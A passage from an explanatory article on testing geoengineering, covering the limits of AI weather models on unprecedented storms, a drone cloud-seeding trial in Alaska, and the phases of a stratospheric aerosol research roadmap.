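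Some models may even remove a nudge. *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?* (2026) reports that when researchers added strong random noise to the starting conditions, Aurora and another model tended to smooth it away. It is unclear whether they would also smooth away a carefully shaped nudge.

Test beds also have to produce events that have never happened. *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of versions of FourCastNet trained on data without the strongest tropical cyclones, roughly Categories 3 to 5. The test set was 20 storms of Category 5, the highest. The storms' central pressures fell below 970 hectopascals, but the typical forecast barely went below 980, which means a much weaker storm. On ordinary global weather, these versions scored about as well as versions trained on all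 the data, so testers relying on the standard scores would have missed the problem.

Versions trained on strong storms in one ocean did considerably better at forecasting them in another. AI models can evidently learn from similar events elsewhere, but a world with decades of artificial particles in the stratosphere has no close historical equivalent. AI models could also have trouble forecasting a deflected storm. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather was better than conventional models at predicting typhoon tracks overall, but worse when a typhoon turned suddenly.

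### What small outdoor trials can show

Outdoor trials work best for effects that are local and quick. *Validation Report* (2026), by the American cloud-seeding company Rainmaker, describes one such trial. On 22 and 23 August 2026, the company's drones flew seven seeding missions over Alaska's Kenai Peninsula within three hours. The company identified seven signs of seeding on weather radar and estimated that they represented 45 to 65 acre-feet of extra precipitation. The average estimate, 57.6 acre-feet, is about 71,000 cubic metres, enough to cover 100 square kilometres to a depth of 0.7 millimetres.

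This is reasonable evidence that the drones affected those clouds, although the company assessed its own trial. The amount of precipitation they added is less certain, because some was already falling and Rainmaker had to estimate how much of the total was natural. The trial also can't show how much water a season of seeding would add.

Cloud seeders can test whether seeding increases precipitation because they have many storms to compare. They could toss a coin before each suitable storm to decide whether to seed it. If seeding adds 10% to a storm's precipitation, and storms vary with a standard deviation of 50%, they would need about 190 seeded and 190 unseeded storms for a 50% chance of a statistically significant result. That could take many years, but it is possible, whereas whole climates can't be randomised.

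The *SAI Research Roadmap*, published by the research organisation Reflective, sets out what outdoor research on stratospheric aerosol injection could establish and in what order. The first outdoor phase would use small experiments to check how particles form and grow, which matters because large particles fall sooner and reflect less light per tonne. Reflective expects this phase to take 4 to 8 years and to remove about 25% of the uncertainty about how well the particles cool the planet.

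The next phase would test whether particles spread around the world as models predict, and Reflective estimates that it would reduce uncertainty by about 66%. It would take 4 to 11 years and cost $270 million to $1.14 billion. If these phases ran one after another, following 2 to 3 years of preliminary work, they would take 10 to 22 years.

None of this would directly test the controller or the climate's response to it. The simulation by Kravitz and colleagues injected 51 million tonnes of sulfur dioxide in its last year, so a trial that released one tonne would have no detectable effect on temperature. Volcanoes provide some larger tests. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991 cooled the planet by about half a degree for a year or two, and a climate model that can't reproduce that cooling shouldn't be used to design a controller. But a single pulse of particles reveals little about the ocean's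 slow response to decades of injections, or about a controller that changes them every year.

In the roadmap's final phase, cooling would have begun, and scientists would check whether its effects matched the predictions. Starting gradually, as in simulations that phase in the cooling over ten years, would leave time to find mistakes while stopping was still fairly safe. Sulfate particles fall out of the stratosphere within a year or two, so if operators had cooled the planet by a tenth of a degree and then stopped, only that tenth of a degree of warming would return. If they had been holding back 1.5 degrees, most of it could return within a decade or two, so switching the controller off would no longer be a safe fallback.
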